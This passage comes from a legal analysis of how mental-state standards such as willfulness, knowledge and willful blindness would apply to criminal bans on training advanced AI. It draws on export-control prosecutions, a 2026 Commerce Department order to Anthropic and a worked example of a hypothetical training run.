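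Two other weapons laws define the offence more by purpose than by a physical marker. The federal biological weapons statute allows a life sentence for knowingly developing a biological agent for use as a weapon. The chemical weapons statute allows any term of years for knowingly developing a chemical weapon, but exempts toxic chemicals intended for peaceful purposes if their type and quantity fit those purposes.

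## Willful violations in export control law

Export control law, like the Atomic Energy Act's licensing rules, allows prison sentences only for willful violations. The government already uses it to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips, and in June 2026 used it to make Anthropic withdraw two of its Claude models.

### Two tracks

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under *§ 4819. Penalties*, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, anyone who willfully violates the Act, or a regulation, order or licence issued under it, faces a fine of up to $1 million. An individual also faces up to 20 years in prison.

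Civil penalties generally require no guilty mental state. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that an earlier export statute allowed them without proof of fault. Section 4819 sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $300,000 figure was adjusted for inflation to $374,474 in January 2025, according to CM Trade Law's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). The adjusted figure still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports.

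For a large company, the maximum civil penalty is usually twice the value of the transaction. The bureau imposed a civil penalty of $252.5 million on Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* explains that this was the legal maximum and most companies settle for less. The bureau had concluded that the equipment was still an American product after work done in South Korea, so sending it on to China required an American licence. A sincere belief that the Korean work took the equipment outside the rules could have defeated a criminal charge, but it was no defence to the civil penalty.

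Section 4819 also makes it unlawful to "permit, or approve" a violation, so it can apply to the executive who approves an illegal shipment as well as the clerk who sends it. After a criminal conviction, the department can bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years. After giving them a chance for a hearing, it can extend that bar to anyone connected with the offender through ownership, control or a "position of responsibility", so an executive who has committed no crime could lose the right to export because of the company's conviction.

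Two related statutes also punish willful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons and military technical data. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under the emergency powers act, twice the usual federal limit.

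### How much law a defendant must know

Sillasse Bryan sold guns on street corners in Brooklyn without a federal licence. He had other people buy pistols for him in Ohio and promised them that he would file off the serial numbers. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had heard of the licensing requirement. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bryan v. United States* (1998) that they did not need any, because a willful violation required only that Bryan knew his conduct was unlawful. His precautions showed that he did.

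Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that this left unclear which law a defendant has to know about. The same problem could arise with AI, since an engineer might know that a training run breaches local electricity rules but not that it also needs a federal licence.

The Court has defined willfulness more strictly in tax cases. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending seminars run by a group that considered the tax system unconstitutional. He claimed to believe that wages were not income. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of the tax law rules out willfulness, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. But Cheek's belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional was no defence, because it showed that he knew what they required and had decided they were invalid.

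*Ratzlaf*, the case about splitting cash transactions, also required knowledge of the law. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000. After learning that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, he went from bank to bank, buying a cheque for less than that amount at each. He knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but the jury could convict him without finding that he knew this was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared him to a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and who might see nothing wrong in it.

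Stevens distinguished both cases in *Bryan* because they concerned highly technical laws that could convict people for apparently innocent conduct. A limit on computing power is also technical, and training a large model looks like ordinary business to anyone who has not heard of the limit, so developers would have a good argument for the stricter reading of "willfully."

Congress could settle the matter by defining "willfully." The term can require even less than it did in *Bryan*. In prosecutions for selling unregistered securities, the government does not have to prove that the seller knew the sale was illegal, according to the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Willfully*, a commentary on jury instructions.

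### The professor's laptop

John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing research. He consulted on an Air Force project to use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of small drones. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company he partly owned, held the contract. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the project's second phase was subject to export controls.

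Roth wanted two of his graduate students to work on the project, an American and Xin Dai, a Chinese national. His former student Daniel Sherman, who helped run the company, objected to Dai. They agreed that Dai would work at the university without the controlled data, but Dai eventually got access to the weekly reports. Roth later proposed replacing Dai with an Iranian student, who had already been near the test equipment several times.

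The university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, told Roth that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it abroad. In May 2006 Roth travelled to China to lecture, carrying a printed project report, a flash drive with more reports and a laptop containing a related weapons proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files in China, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

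A jury convicted him on all counts, including 15 of exporting military data or services without a licence. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Sherman, who had pleaded guilty, received 14 months.

On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List, the official list of controlled military goods and data. Judge Boyce Martin followed *Bryan* and held that Roth only had to know that exporting them was unlawful. Martin thought an ordinary citizen might break a confusing tax law by accident, but that only educated people with unusual access to military technology could export it. Roth repeated his argument in a petition to the Supreme Court, but Export Law Blog reports that the petition failed.

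Roth's case is the closest precedent for imprisoning an AI researcher over knowledge rather than goods. The people who can train the most powerful models are also a small, educated group, so Martin's reasoning would help prosecutors answer the argument that a computing limit is too technical for the *Bryan* standard. But Roth broke the law only by sharing his research, while S. 5493 could make doing the research a crime.

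Roth's conviction also depended heavily on the warnings. He maintained that the subject of his research was already public, and the jury might have believed him if Witherspoon had never looked at the data. A researcher whose employer had no export control officer would have been much harder to convict.

### Cadence Design Systems

Cadence, a Californian company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. The Commerce Department had put the university on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers thought to simulate nuclear explosions.

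According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company's export control officer emailed staff on the day of the listing that sales would need a licence. Sales to the customer continued under another name, Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use only that name in English, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees in China hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff. The company exported its tools at least 59 times before ending the relationship in 2020.

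Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of more than $95 million. Each agency credited part of the other's penalty, which brought the total down to about $140.6 million. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the criminal figure includes about $45 million in forfeited property, so the fine was about $73 million. Prosecutors had taken 20% off the maximum fine, which must have been about $91 million. That is about twice the forfeited sum and far above the statute's $1 million limit, so the maximum probably came from the general rule allowing fines of twice the gain. The rule worked here because Cadence's sales had produced a gain, which a training run halted early would not.

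In *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc.* (2025), the Justice Department charged only the company. The email from the head of sales would have been good evidence that this person acted willfully, since someone who thought the sales were legal would have had little reason to hide the customer. But China does not extradite its citizens to the United States. The concealment also made it harder to show that managers in California knew.

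### AI chips for China

Individuals have been much more exposed to liability in the AI chip cases. Since 2022, the United States has required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes relabelled goods, transit points in South-East Asia and companies that appeared legitimate.

The largest case concerns servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One of them, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls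 and obstruct justice. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. In a separate case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company's owner.

| Defendant | Alleged or admitted conduct | Charge or plea |
|---|---|---|
| Two people behind a trading company in El Monte, California | Sending Nvidia chips to China through other countries | Charged August 2025 |
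| Alan Hao Hsu, owner of Hao Global in Texas | Exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips | Guilty plea, October 2025 |
| Four men in a Florida case | Exporting chips through a company that posed as an estate agent | Charged November 2025 |
| Ting-Wei Sun, contractor | Diverting AI servers to China | Guilty plea, October 2026 |
| Super Micro co-founder | Conspiring in the same scheme | Charged March 2026; denies it |
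| Another associate of Super Micro | Conspiring in the same scheme | Charged March 2026 |
| Owner of a Californian technology company | Helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers | Arrested |

Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities and faced up to ten years in prison instead of the 20 allowed under section 4819.

Willfulness is relatively easy to prove against smugglers because disguising a shipment is evidence that they knew they were breaking the law. Prosecutors can use a false label on a box of chips in much the same way as Bryan's promise to file the serial numbers off guns. An AI company that trained a forbidden model openly, on its lawyers' advice, would leave no such evidence.

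### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any country or to make them available to any foreign person, even inside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

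Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributed the order to a reported way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company considered the bypass narrow and no reason to recall the model. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department sent a second letter allowing Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW reported that the department lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month, after the company agreed to detect and deal with security risks.

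If Anthropic had left the models running, anyone who willfully continued or approved service to foreign users could have faced up to 20 years in prison. The maximum financial penalties would have depended on how the government counted violations. If it had counted access by 1,000 foreign customers as 1,000 violations, the maximum civil penalty would have been at least $374 million and the maximum criminal fine $1 billion. The department could also have barred the company from exporting anything the department controlled.

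Prosecutors would have had little trouble proving that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew about the requirement, because Lutnick had addressed the letter to him. It would have been harder to prove that letting a foreigner use a model is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

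Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code, so the company has not released the underlying technology to them. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its replies. But the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

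The government had better arguments about some other kinds of access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the weights the clearest case because they are the technology itself. A charge that Anthropic had let a foreign employee in California open the weights would have resembled the charge that Roth let Dai see the drone data. Rozenshtein also thinks the rules arguably cover particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Even then, prosecutors would have had to identify the controlled item that the information helped someone develop or use, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name one.

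Amodei might have argued that he sincerely believed the letter went beyond the department's powers. A court would probably have concluded that he understood the rule and chose to ignore it, like Cheek, who believed the tax laws were unconstitutional. In *Cheek*, however, the Court stressed that the defendant could have tested his argument in court without breaking the law. Anthropic had less opportunity to do that, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review. A customer with employees in Canada did sue over the order, claiming among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. If that claim was right, disobeying the order would not have been a violation, whatever Amodei believed.

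### Hawley's bill on China

Congress can also attach these penalties to new bans on AI. In January 2025, Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban trade in AI technology between the United States and China and restrict American AI research in China or with certain Chinese institutions. Violations of the trade bans would carry the penalties in section 4819. Like S. 5493, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends.

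A person who downloaded a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek could face 20 years in prison only if they knew the download was illegal, though critics warned that anyone who downloaded one could face that sentence. A student who had never heard of the ban would have a defence to the criminal charge, but might still owe a civil penalty of up to $374,474. A ban that ordinary people could break at home therefore needs a lower maximum civil penalty, or at least a warning before the first penalty.

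### Should an AI ban require willfulness?

A willfulness requirement suits a rule that few people know. A university team might rent computing power for a climate model without realising that a new law counts the computing operations. Imprisoning anyone for that would be harsh, and a civil penalty would be enough to make the next team check the rules. The requirement also protects a company that misreads an unclear rule, which matters for an AI law because its definitions will probably need several revisions.

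The drawback of requiring willfulness is that it protects people who know less. An executive who never asks the lawyers about a training run is harder to convict than one who asks and ignores the answer, unless prosecutors can prove the executive deliberately avoided finding out or Congress also allows conviction without fault.

After *Ratzlaf*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that defendants knew splitting transactions was illegal, according to the Justice Department's *2033. Structuring*. Congress then removed the willfulness requirement but still required that the defendant meant to avoid the bank's report. An AI law could likewise punish anyone who splits a training run to stay below the limit, whether or not they know that splitting is a crime.

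The experience with guns was less discouraging. When Congress added a willfulness requirement to the gun law in 1986, one opponent predicted that it would be "next to impossible" to convict dealers. By the time of *Bryan*, even a defence lawyers' association supporting the defendant accepted that the prediction was exaggerated.

### Proof by notice

The government can often create the missing evidence in advance by telling people what the law requires. Stevens listed earlier cases in which courts had found that gun dealers acted willfully. In one, inspectors had visited the dealer, pointed out his violations, explained the rules and left him a pamphlet. The Treasury proposed making banks tell their customers about the law on splitting transactions, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. A customer who had received that notice could hardly have claimed, as Ratzlaf did, that he didn't know splitting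 transactions was illegal.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was a formal notice known as an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that the order to Anthropic had not needed a review by other agencies.

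The speed would be useful if a regulator discovered a dangerous training run in progress. But one official can also use a private letter to expose a company's staff to prison without publishing a standard or giving reasons. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order was neither transparent nor based on technical facts. An AI law could reserve the letters for emergencies and make each one expire after a few weeks unless the regulator justified it to a court.

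For planned training runs, a licence condition would be fairer, because the developer would know the rule before starting. Roth's subcontract worked this way, since his signature showed he knew the project was subject to export controls. An AI regulator could require the chief executive and the head of research to sign a statement of the limit on each large run. Section 4819 also treats statements to the Commerce Department as continuing in effect, and requires people to correct them once a reasonably prudent person would see that the facts have changed. Under a similar duty, a developer that had declared a run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to tell the regulator if it was going to exceed that figure.

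A regulator cannot give notice to a developer it doesn't know about, although a secret project would probably leave the same kind of evidence as the chip smugglers' false labels. Notice also proves only that an executive knew the rule. Prosecutors would still have to show that the executive knew the training run had exceeded the limit, so the licence should require staff to send usage reports to the people who signed it.

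## One training run judged under each rule

Suppose on 1 March a company starts training a model for a coding product. It plans to use 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 87 days. The head of research has designed the run, the chief executive has approved it, an engineer starts it, and an investor has paid half the cost. The company's lawyers have advised that a coding product falls outside the ban on superintelligence. Nobody considers whether the model might become able to do AI research.

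On 13 April, halfway through, the company's testers pause the run and find that the model can plan, carry out and interpret AI experiments without help. They send a full report to the head of research, who passes on two lines to the chief executive saying that the model has made good progress as a research assistant and that testing will continue. On 20 April the head of research tells the engineer to restart the run. The engineer has not seen the report but has heard a colleague joke that the model will soon have their jobs. The chief executive sees the restart on a schedule and does not object. The investor, who has heard only about the coding product, pays the other half.

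We assume for now that the crime is to develop, possess or fund a system that can automate AI research. That ability comes first among the precursor traits in S. 5493, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). For the British column, we assume that the company does the work in Britain under ControlAI's draft and that ministers have made the necessary regulations.

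Each table entry is based only on what the person had done and knew by the end of that day. It also assumes prosecutors can prove what the model could do by 13 April. "Likely" means a conviction is more likely than not.

| Person and date | Strict liability with *Park* | Negligence | American recklessness | British bill's recklessness | Knowledge | Willfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research, launch | Yes | Likely | No | Unclear | No | No |
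| Head of research, test result | Yes | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Head of research, restart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | Unclear |
| Chief executive, launch | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Chief executive, test result | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Chief executive, restart | Yes | Likely | Unclear | Likely | No | No |
| Engineer, launch | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
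| Engineer, test result | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Engineer, restart | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Likely | No | No |
| Investor, launch | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Investor, test result | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Investor, restart | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No |

### Guilt at launch

Under strict liability, all four are guilty from the launch, but only in hindsight, because the launch became criminal when the model acquired the forbidden ability. That happened perhaps in early April, on a day that nobody could later identify. If inspectors had closed the project in its first week, there would have been no system with that ability and no completed crime.

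The *Park* rule covers the head of research and the chief executive because either could have cancelled the run, and for the same reason they could hardly claim that preventing the violation was impossible. The engineer could not have cancelled it but is guilty of personally developing the system. The investor is guilty only because the American bill forbids funding as well as development.

Negligence depends on what a careful person in the same job would have foreseen. Since METR has already attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, a careful head of research would have considered whether a very large coding model could do AI research. The case against the chief executive is weaker at launch, because a chief executive can reasonably expect the head of research to raise such a risk. It is stronger by the restart, when a careful chief executive would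 have asked what the model's progress as a research assistant meant.

### The week after the test

The hardest entries in the table concern the head of research on 13 April. The testers have stopped the run, so nobody is developing anything, but the head of research now knowingly controls a saved copy of a forbidden system. If possession is a crime, a careful developer who tests a model, finds the ability and stops could be guilty within minutes of reading the report.

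American courts disagree about a similar problem with guns. In *United States v. Mason* (2000), a delivery driver with a criminal record said he had found a gun near a school and meant to give it to a police officer on his route. A federal appeals court held that the jury should have considered this as a defence. Other appeals courts have refused to recognise the defence. A ban on possessing AI systems should settle the matter by giving a developer a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, to report the system and secure it. The head of research in this example would still be guilty, because they kept quiet for a week.

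ControlAI's draft has no possession offence, so the test result alone adds little to anyone's criminal liability. A minister who heard about the result could stop the work by issuing a suspension notice under clause 26. Clause 29 also allows emergency directions when a precursor skill reaches a dangerous level, but the draft classes automated AI research as an accelerant, not a skill. If the model were good at nothing else on the draft's lists, the minister could not issue an emergency direction.

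### Guilt at the restart

By 20 April the head of research knows what the model can do and trains it further anyway, which satisfies both recklessness and knowledge. Willfulness is less certain because of the lawyers' advice. A defendant who relies on a lawyer's advice normally has to show that the lawyer had all the important facts, and these lawyers gave their opinion before the test. If the head of research never told them about the result, a jury could easily conclude that the head of research withheld it because it would have changed their advice.

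Whether the chief executive is reckless depends on how he or she understood those two lines. A former researcher might have seen at once that the model could run experiments, while a former banker might have thought of a better search engine. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as a message in which the executive asked whether the result would cause trouble with the regulator.

The British entries are uncertain for a different reason. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk only if a precursor skill has materially improved, so the presumption does not directly cover an improvement in AI research. Prosecutors would probably test the model for hacking too, because the presumption would apply if its coding ability had made it materially better at hacking.

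If the head of research or the company is guilty, clause 22 would also cover the engineer as a participant, unless the engineer could meet all the conditions of the defence. An engineer who heard the joke and asked no questions would struggle to show that they took all reasonable steps. Under clause 10, anyone who commits an offence and continues the activity commits it again each day. An engineer who was innocent on 20 April, read the report on the 25th and kept the run going could be guilty from that day.

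The investor might also be "partly responsible" under clause 22. Even an investor in New York might be covered, because clause 38 treats people as acting in Britain if they direct, control or materially influence activities there. A court may consider "governance, approval or funding decisions" when deciding whether they did. A pension fund that bought a small stake would have little influence, but an investor who released the second payment only after approving the project's technical goals would have much more.

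### Why a knowledge rule applies so late

Under the knowledge rule, nobody can be guilty during the first 43 days, because nobody knows what the model can do. By then the company has used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the forbidden system already exists, so the threat of prosecution comes too late to prevent it, though it can still discourage the restart.

This problem is much less common in older regulatory crimes. The manager of a sewage plant knows what is in the pipe before opening the valve, and a machinist can ask what the parts are for. AI developers can only forecast from smaller models, and a forecast usually proves awareness of a risk rather than knowledge of a fact.

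The rule also gives developers a reason not to test. If a rival company trained the same model on the same dates but ran no tests until release, its head of research would not be guilty of a knowing violation on 20 April, even though its model would be just as capable and its staff would have been less careful. The rule also rewards the two-line summary, because the full report would have given the chief executive the knowledge that prosecutors must prove.

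The American recklessness standard reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a head of research who never considers whether the model can do research is still innocent. A court can treat the failure to test as evidence of guilt under either negligence or the British definition of recklessness.

Another way to encourage testing is to reward people who report what they find. Clause 23 of ControlAI's draft requires ministers to reduce the liability of people who provide information that materially helps to identify or prosecute someone else's offence, if they come forward before they are under investigation themselves. The engineer could use this after learning why the run had stopped. The same clause would protect the company for reporting an accidental result, but only if it could show that it had taken prescribed precautions. This condition is presumably meant to exclude companies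 that took none.

### Deliberate avoidance of knowledge

American courts partly fill the gap by treating deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. In *Global-Tech* (2011), the French company SEB had invented a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one locally, so it carried no American patent markings, and copied almost everything except its appearance. The subsidiary then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's, and the lawyer found no infringement.

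Justice Samuel Alito held that the jury could find the company had blinded itself to the patent. The company chose an overseas model to copy, although its chief executive knew that products made for the American market usually carried patent markings, and it withheld the most helpful fact from the lawyer. Alito distinguished this from recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial risk.

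The training example does not easily meet the two requirements, a belief that the fact is highly probable and a deliberate step to avoid confirming it. The chief executive read an ambiguous summary and did nothing, which may be careless but is not obviously a deliberate step. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a man had rented a house to an illegal gambling business and could easily have driven past to see what his tenants were doing, but didn't. The appeals court held that failing to investigate was not the same as acting to avoid knowledge, and ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly invited the jury to equate the two.

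The result would change if the chief executive had told staff to keep test reports out of the monthly briefing, or had asked for short summaries in order to deny having understood them. It would also change if the head of research had cancelled the April test after early signs that the model could run experiments. But the rival company that never planned a test would still escape liability, because its executives had never considered the ability and so did not believe it was highly probable.

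Investors can be willfully blind too. Frederic Bourke, a founder of the handbag company Dooney & Bourke, invested in Viktor Kozeny's scheme to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company. Kozeny was bribing officials. In a recorded call, Bourke discussed what would happen if his partners turned out to be paying bribes. He and other investors had set up separate American companies, partly to protect themselves from liability. A jury convicted him of conspiring to break the law against foreign bribery, and he received a sentence of a year and a day. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. The investor in the coding company has done nothing comparable, but a message asking the founders to stop sending safety reports would look much more like willful blindness.

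Congress can relax the rule for a particular crime. The foreign bribery statute treats people as knowing a fact if they are aware that it is highly probable, unless they actually believe it is untrue. It does not also require a deliberate step. In an AI ban, that wording would cover an executive who was nearly sure what a test would show and let the date pass, but not one who had given the matter no thought.

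### An offence based on computing power

Most of these difficulties disappear if the crime is starting, without a licence, a run that the developer plans to take above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. On 1 March, everyone who worked on the budget knew the run's planned size. The table below compares the two offences under the knowledge rule, assuming the company has no licence.

| Person | Guilty of the capability offence from | Guilty of the computing offence from |
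|---|---|---|
| Head of research | The restart, or possibly the test result | The launch |
| Chief executive | Never, on these facts | The launch |
| Engineer | Never, on these facts | The launch, if aware that there was no licence |
| Investor | Never, on these facts | The launch, if funding is covered and the investor knew both the size and that there was no licence |

The word "plans" in this offence makes it illegal to start a run that is meant to exceed the limit, so inspectors could act on the first day. The example run would not pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold for the pause in S. 5493, until about 30 March. If the law forbade only training beyond the limit, inspectors who arrived in the second week would have to rely on a charge of attempt.

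In 2025 Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argued against defining a ban on advanced AI by its outcome, such as human extinction, because regulators have to act before the harm and after an extinction there would be nobody to prosecute. Hernández pointed out that nuclear and missile controls instead use measurable precursors, including 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A clear threshold would also make it harder for companies to copy multinationals, which go right up to the edge of tax evasion and use audited accounts to prove they stayed legal.

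This is a convincing argument against an outcome test, but Hernández's own examples of possible thresholds were mostly capabilities: a system copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale, and deceiving people systematically. Under a capability test, the law can apply before a disaster, but the developer may still not discover the crime until after committing it.

A lawyer in Tokyo replied that clear thresholds may be part of the problem, because companies plan around them. Japan's tax authority keeps some of its limits vague and penalises companies that exploit gaps in bad faith. It also publishes answers to company lawyers' questions, but does not consider itself bound by them when a company abuses them. An AI regulator could do the same. Hernández doubted that such subjective decisions after the event would work for multinationals, which might move their most dangerous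 projects abroad. He thought strict liability would be necessary. The reply was that any international ban, however worded, would have to deal with companies moving abroad.

The Japanese approach would suit a regulator that can refuse licences or impose civil penalties, but not a crime with a 20-year maximum sentence, because American courts strike down criminal laws whose meaning depends on an official's discretion. The coding company's lawyers could reasonably ask for an informal answer about their product, but the head of research should not go to prison just because the regulator later changed its mind.

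A computing offence would also punish the company if its model was useless for research, and would not cover a competitor that reached the same ability using 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A legislature could therefore combine a computing offence at launch with a duty to stop and report if a test reveals a forbidden ability. The restart would then be a crime because the head of research had read the report and broken that duty, and the jury would not have to decide how close the model was to superintelligence.

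S. 5493 would impose similar duties by requiring development plans and release approvals. A prosecutor can use the department's files to prove that a company didn't submit a plan. But if the company needs approval only before a public release, it could restart the run and use the finished model internally without breaking that rule. Requiring approval before each major stage of training would also cover the restart.

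### Engineers who follow instructions

Prosecutors don't need the officer doctrine to charge an engineer, because the person who types the restart command is developing the system. Under the knowledge rule, the engineer in this example is innocent only because they hadn't read the report. If they had, they would face the same maximum sentence as the head of research.

Under section 2 of Title 18, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime is punishable as if they had committed it. A tester who knew the result, intended the training to continue, and prepared the saved model for the restart could be guilty under this section, but a tester who only wrote the report would not be.

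The same section applies to anyone who willfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves. The head of research therefore cannot escape liability by giving the order to an engineer who is innocent because they do not know what the model can do.

Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the general federal statute, at least one conspirator must also take some step towards the crime, and the maximum sentence is five years. The head of research and an engineer would be conspirators if both had read the report and they agreed to restart the run. The chief executive's silence would not be enough to prove agreement, but it might help alongside other evidence. Conspiracy fits badly with an offence that requires only recklessness, because conspirators must intend the crime.

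Conspirators can also be guilty of one another's crimes. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's convictions for his brother Walter's tax offences because they were a foreseeable part of the brothers' plan. Walter committed some of them while Daniel was in prison. If several researchers agreed to conceal the April test and one of them lied to the regulator, the others could be guilty of that lie.

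Following orders is not a defence in itself. Fear of losing a job does not amount to duress, because duress normally requires an immediate threat of death or serious injury. Betty Vinson, an accounting manager at the telecoms company WorldCom, considered resigning when her superiors told her to make false entries in the accounts, but she stayed and made them. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy and securities fraud, and in 2005 received five months in prison and five months of home detention. The judge considered her among the least culpable members of the conspiracy, but said it might have ended early if she had refused.

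Engineers have received longer sentences. James Liang helped develop the software that Volkswagen used to cheat American emissions tests. His lawyers presented him as a loyal employee who had not been behind the scheme. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with prosecutors, but was still sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2017.

An order matters more when it changes what the engineer believes. If the head of research said the lawyers had approved the restart, the engineer might sincerely think it was legal, which would be a defence to a willful offence. A sincere belief that the company had a licence could also be a defence to a knowing offence, as in *Ruan*. A drafter who wants to protect junior staff without excusing obedience like Vinson's could require companies to attach the test result and the licence to every restart order, so that engineers know what they are being told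 to do.

### Signed certificates

Companies can also settle responsibility in advance by having executives certify particular facts. Congress required this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 1350 of Title 18, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so willfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

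Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to go on trial under this provision. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

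Scrushy's signature proved that he had certified the accounts, but not that he knew they were false. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, although he also denied knowing about the fraud and had left the company before the certification rule existed. The jurors' beliefs about each man evidently mattered more than the certificate. In 2009 an Alabama judge ordered Scrushy to pay nearly $2.9 billion in a civil case about the HealthSouth fraud, where the standard of proof was lower.

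Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's finance chiefs, was reluctant to sign the first required certificate in August 2002 but eventually did, and went to the authorities the following year. He pleaded guilty to false certification among other crimes and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. A certificate may therefore be more useful for making a subordinate who knows about wrongdoing hesitate than for convicting a chief executive who denies everything.

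An AI law could improve on section 1350 by making executives certify what they have done themselves. If the coding company's chief executive had to certify before the restart that the model could not automate AI research, prosecutors would face the same problem as in Scrushy's case. If the chief executive instead had to certify having read the full test report of 13 April, prosecutors would only have to prove that he or she had not read it. A chief executive who signed truthfully would know the result and could no longer use the two-line summary as a defence.

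Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley separately requires the same officers to certify that they have designed internal controls to make sure that important information reaches them. The coding company's head of research could likewise have to certify that the summary for the chief executive left out nothing important. The person who softened the result could then be prosecuted for it. The regulator should limit these certificates to a few points in each run, because executives who sign dozens a month will soon stop reading them.

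### Britain's bank-failure offence

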